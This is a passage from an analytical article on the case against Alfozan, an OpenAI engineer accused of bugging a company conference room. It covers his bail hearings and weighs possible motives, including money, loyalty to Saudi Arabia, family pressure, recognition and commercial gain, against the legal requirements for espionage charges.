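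The OpenAI recordings date from throughout September, but the device in the conference room had been there for only about two days when staff found it. Most of the recordings presumably came from other devices or earlier occasions. It isn't clear how many were of meetings Alfozan attended. This matters because federal law generally lets people record conversations they are part of, and a recording of his own team would be much weaker evidence than one of executives in a room he wasn't supposed to use.

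### From detention to bail

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse denied Alfozan bail on 19 October. The Saudi consulate had offered to cover the full amount of his bond, an offer that Tse said read like "a complete blank check" (Metz and Mekelburg, *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*). Tse wondered whether Alfozan would be risking anything of his own. Prosecutors said they were still investigating and might bring more charges (Deccan Chronicle, *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing*, 2026).

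A month later prosecutors had not brought any such charges. District Judge Vince Chhabria, who had acquitted Linwei Ding of economic espionage in August, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in jail unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge. Prosecutors then said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But on 23 November they told the court that many of the recordings included possible trade secrets. The next day prosecutor Nick Parker said they had "certainly" found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer.

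These statements can be reconciled, because a person can have a trade secret on a computer without stealing it. Theft requires an intention to benefit someone other than the owner. The prosecutors also objected that the defence was treating the investigation as complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

Tse ordered Alfozan's release on 24 November on a $1 million bond. Alfozan had to put up $500,000, and three old friends guaranteed the rest. He must wear an ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in northern California. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in NDTV's *No Spy Story*. He was explaining why one eavesdropping charge did not justify jail, so his remark does not clear Alfozan of spying.

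The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, arguing that Alfozan's Saudi connections gave him as much reason to flee as before. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that the hearing was due on 3 December. News outlets do not seem to have reported the outcome of the hearing by the following day. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

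### What the Saudi connections show

Most of the public evidence about Saudi Arabia comes from the argument over bail. Prosecutors were trying to show that Alfozan might flee, which is much easier than showing that he spied.

| Fact or claim | Prosecutors' interpretation | Defence account or another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A Saudi royal messaged him throughout 2025 and 2026 | He has close ties to Saudi Arabia and a job waiting there | The royal was offering a job, and prosecutors do not allege that he asked for recordings |
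| The family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October | He was about to leave the country | His wife's right to stay ended that day, and he was due to start two months of parental leave |
| A Saudi military officer paid for his wife and baby to leave on 10 October | The Saudi government was helping the family | The officer was his wife's brother-in-law |
| The consulate offered to pay for his bond | He could flee at no cost to himself | He offered about $1 million of his own, which his lawyers called all his wealth |
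| Investigators found several electronic devices at his home | He might have had more surveillance equipment | His lawyers said the devices monitored heating, water use and the cat's litter box |

The consulate's offer is a reasonable cause for concern that Alfozan might flee. In 2016 the Saudi consulate provided bail money for a Saudi student charged over a fatal crash in Oregon, and he disappeared shortly before his trial. Nobody had accused the student of spying, so the offer is weak evidence that Alfozan was working for the Saudi government.

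The defence explanations mostly concern Alfozan's travel plans and personal ties. They may explain why he was going to Saudi Arabia, but not why a recorder was behind a television at OpenAI. His lawyer, David Rizk, has said only that most or all of the government's concerns will prove "illusory". If Alfozan did not plant the device, or had no wish to use the recordings, there may be no spying to explain. The explanations below assume that prosecutors are right about the device.

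### Money

OpenAI paid Alfozan $385,000 a year and gave him $2.2 million in equity when he joined. When the royal urged him to come to Saudi Arabia, he allegedly agreed but said he would not leave until his stock had vested. Money seems to have influenced when he would change jobs, as it would for almost anyone with unvested shares.

Money seems a less likely motive for the recordings. Prosecutors have not alleged that anyone paid or offered to pay for them, and he would probably lose the shares he was waiting for if he was caught. If he did plant the device, that risk did not deter him, perhaps because he thought nobody would find it. A secret payment would make bribery a much more likely explanation. So would a Saudi employment contract that rewarded him for supplying information about OpenAI, but a large salary alone would not, since engineers from leading AI companies can earn one legally.

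### Loyalty to Saudi Arabia

In May 2026 the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more than the US!" Alfozan allegedly replied "100", which prosecutors interpret as agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). The message was a direct appeal to patriotism, and Alfozan's frequent visits to Saudi Arabia suggest that the country still mattered to him.

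But he had also applied for American citizenship, and his lawyers say he was close to getting it. Many people feel attached to two countries, and a one-word reply to an enthusiastic message could just be polite. His decision to wait for his shares suggests that any duty he felt was not urgent. Messages or notes in which he said the recordings would help Saudi Arabia would be much better evidence of a patriotic motive.

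### Family

Alfozan had a three-month-old son, and his wife was about to lose her right to stay in the United States. His lawyers said she had since received permission to return. Together, the immigration deadline and parental leave are an ordinary explanation for a trip home, even on one-way tickets, but not an obvious reason for him to record executives.

He could also be pressured through his relatives in Saudi Arabia, but prosecutors have not alleged that anyone threatened them. The known help with flights and bail came after his arrest. A threat or promise made before September would be important evidence. If there was a threat, he may be less willing to talk about it while his wife and son are in Saudi Arabia.

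### Recognition

The royal told Alfozan in a message that a country needed him. Alfozan was also applying to the "2030 Leaders" programme of the Misk Foundation, a Saudi organisation that Mohammed bin Salman founded. At OpenAI he was an engineer without access to executive meetings. If he expected to become a leader at home, he might have resented that or wanted to know how leaders make decisions.

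That is speculation, because nothing public shows that he felt overlooked. Applying to a leadership programme is normal for an ambitious professional. Messages complaining about his position at OpenAI would support this explanation, especially if he sent them before the first recordings. A promise of a senior title in return for inside information would be stronger evidence of a wish for recognition, but it would also indicate a deal.

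### A relationship with the royal

Contact with the royal lasted through 2025 and 2026, and the last known message was on 5 October, four days before the arrest. A long friendship could have made it easier to ask for a favour. Burkett describes recruitment as starting with small favours and moving to larger requests, but the only request in the published messages, repeated several times, is that Alfozan leave OpenAI and work in Saudi Arabia.

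That request fits a job offer better than an attempt to run a spy inside OpenAI, because someone who wanted a continuing source there would usually want him to stay. It could still fit a plan to hire him along with whatever he had collected. According to UA.News, the filing does not accuse the royal of telling him to install a recorder or steal information.

The complete message history would help show whether the requests changed over time. According to his lawyer, Alfozan let investigators look at his phone. If they found no requests for secrets on it, that would be evidence against a covert relationship, though the two men could have talked in person or used another device.

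### A private or commercial motive

Alfozan may have wanted the recordings for himself. Prosecutors say he was pursuing business opportunities in Saudi Arabia, and he once had a role in venture capital, as Bot Mutiny reports. Knowing OpenAI's plans and partnership terms could help someone win investors, negotiate with the company or impress a new employer. He filed the recordings carefully, which suggests that he expected to use them again. If he did want them for himself, the case would resemble Ding's theft from Google.

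Even the searches about Saudi officials fit this explanation, since a person planning a career in Saudi AI would want to know what OpenAI was discussing with the government there. Alfozan could also have acted from curiosity or worry about his own future at the company, though the number of recordings and the alleged plan to collect the devices before he left make idle curiosity less likely. A business plan that used the material, or a message offering it to an investor, would support a commercial motive. Records of who could open the Dropbox files might help most. If only Alfozan could open them, he may have wanted them for himself or planned to hand them over later.

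### Proving that a state was involved

Prosecutors could prove economic espionage against Alfozan without showing that the royal ordered the recordings. In the Ding case, Chhabria ruled that the offence does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors would still have to prove that Alfozan took trade secrets intending or knowing that they would benefit the Saudi government.

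Timing undid Ding's espionage convictions. It would be less of a problem here, because Alfozan was already talking to the royal when he allegedly made the recordings. But wanting to work for a Saudi AI initiative does not prove that he meant to bring it OpenAI's secrets.

To convict him as an unregistered foreign agent, as a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo in the Twitter case, prosecutors would have to show that he agreed to act under the direction or control of a foreign government or official. An instruction from the royal could therefore matter much more for that charge.

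### When a job offer resembles an approach

Gulf states openly recruit AI researchers, so an invitation to join a Saudi project would not have looked strange to Alfozan or his colleagues. A covert recruiter could begin with the same praise and offer. A manager at OpenAI who saw the message from May would reasonably have concluded that an engineer might leave. Treating every such message as suspected espionage would punish people for looking for work and encourage them to hide ordinary offers.

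The alleged recordings made this more than a possible job change. When OpenAI found the recording device, it didn't know why anyone had put it there. Investigators have since searched the defendant's devices and reviewed his messages, but the public evidence doesn't show whom the recordings were for. The trial may not show this either, because a jury can convict him of eavesdropping without deciding why he did it.
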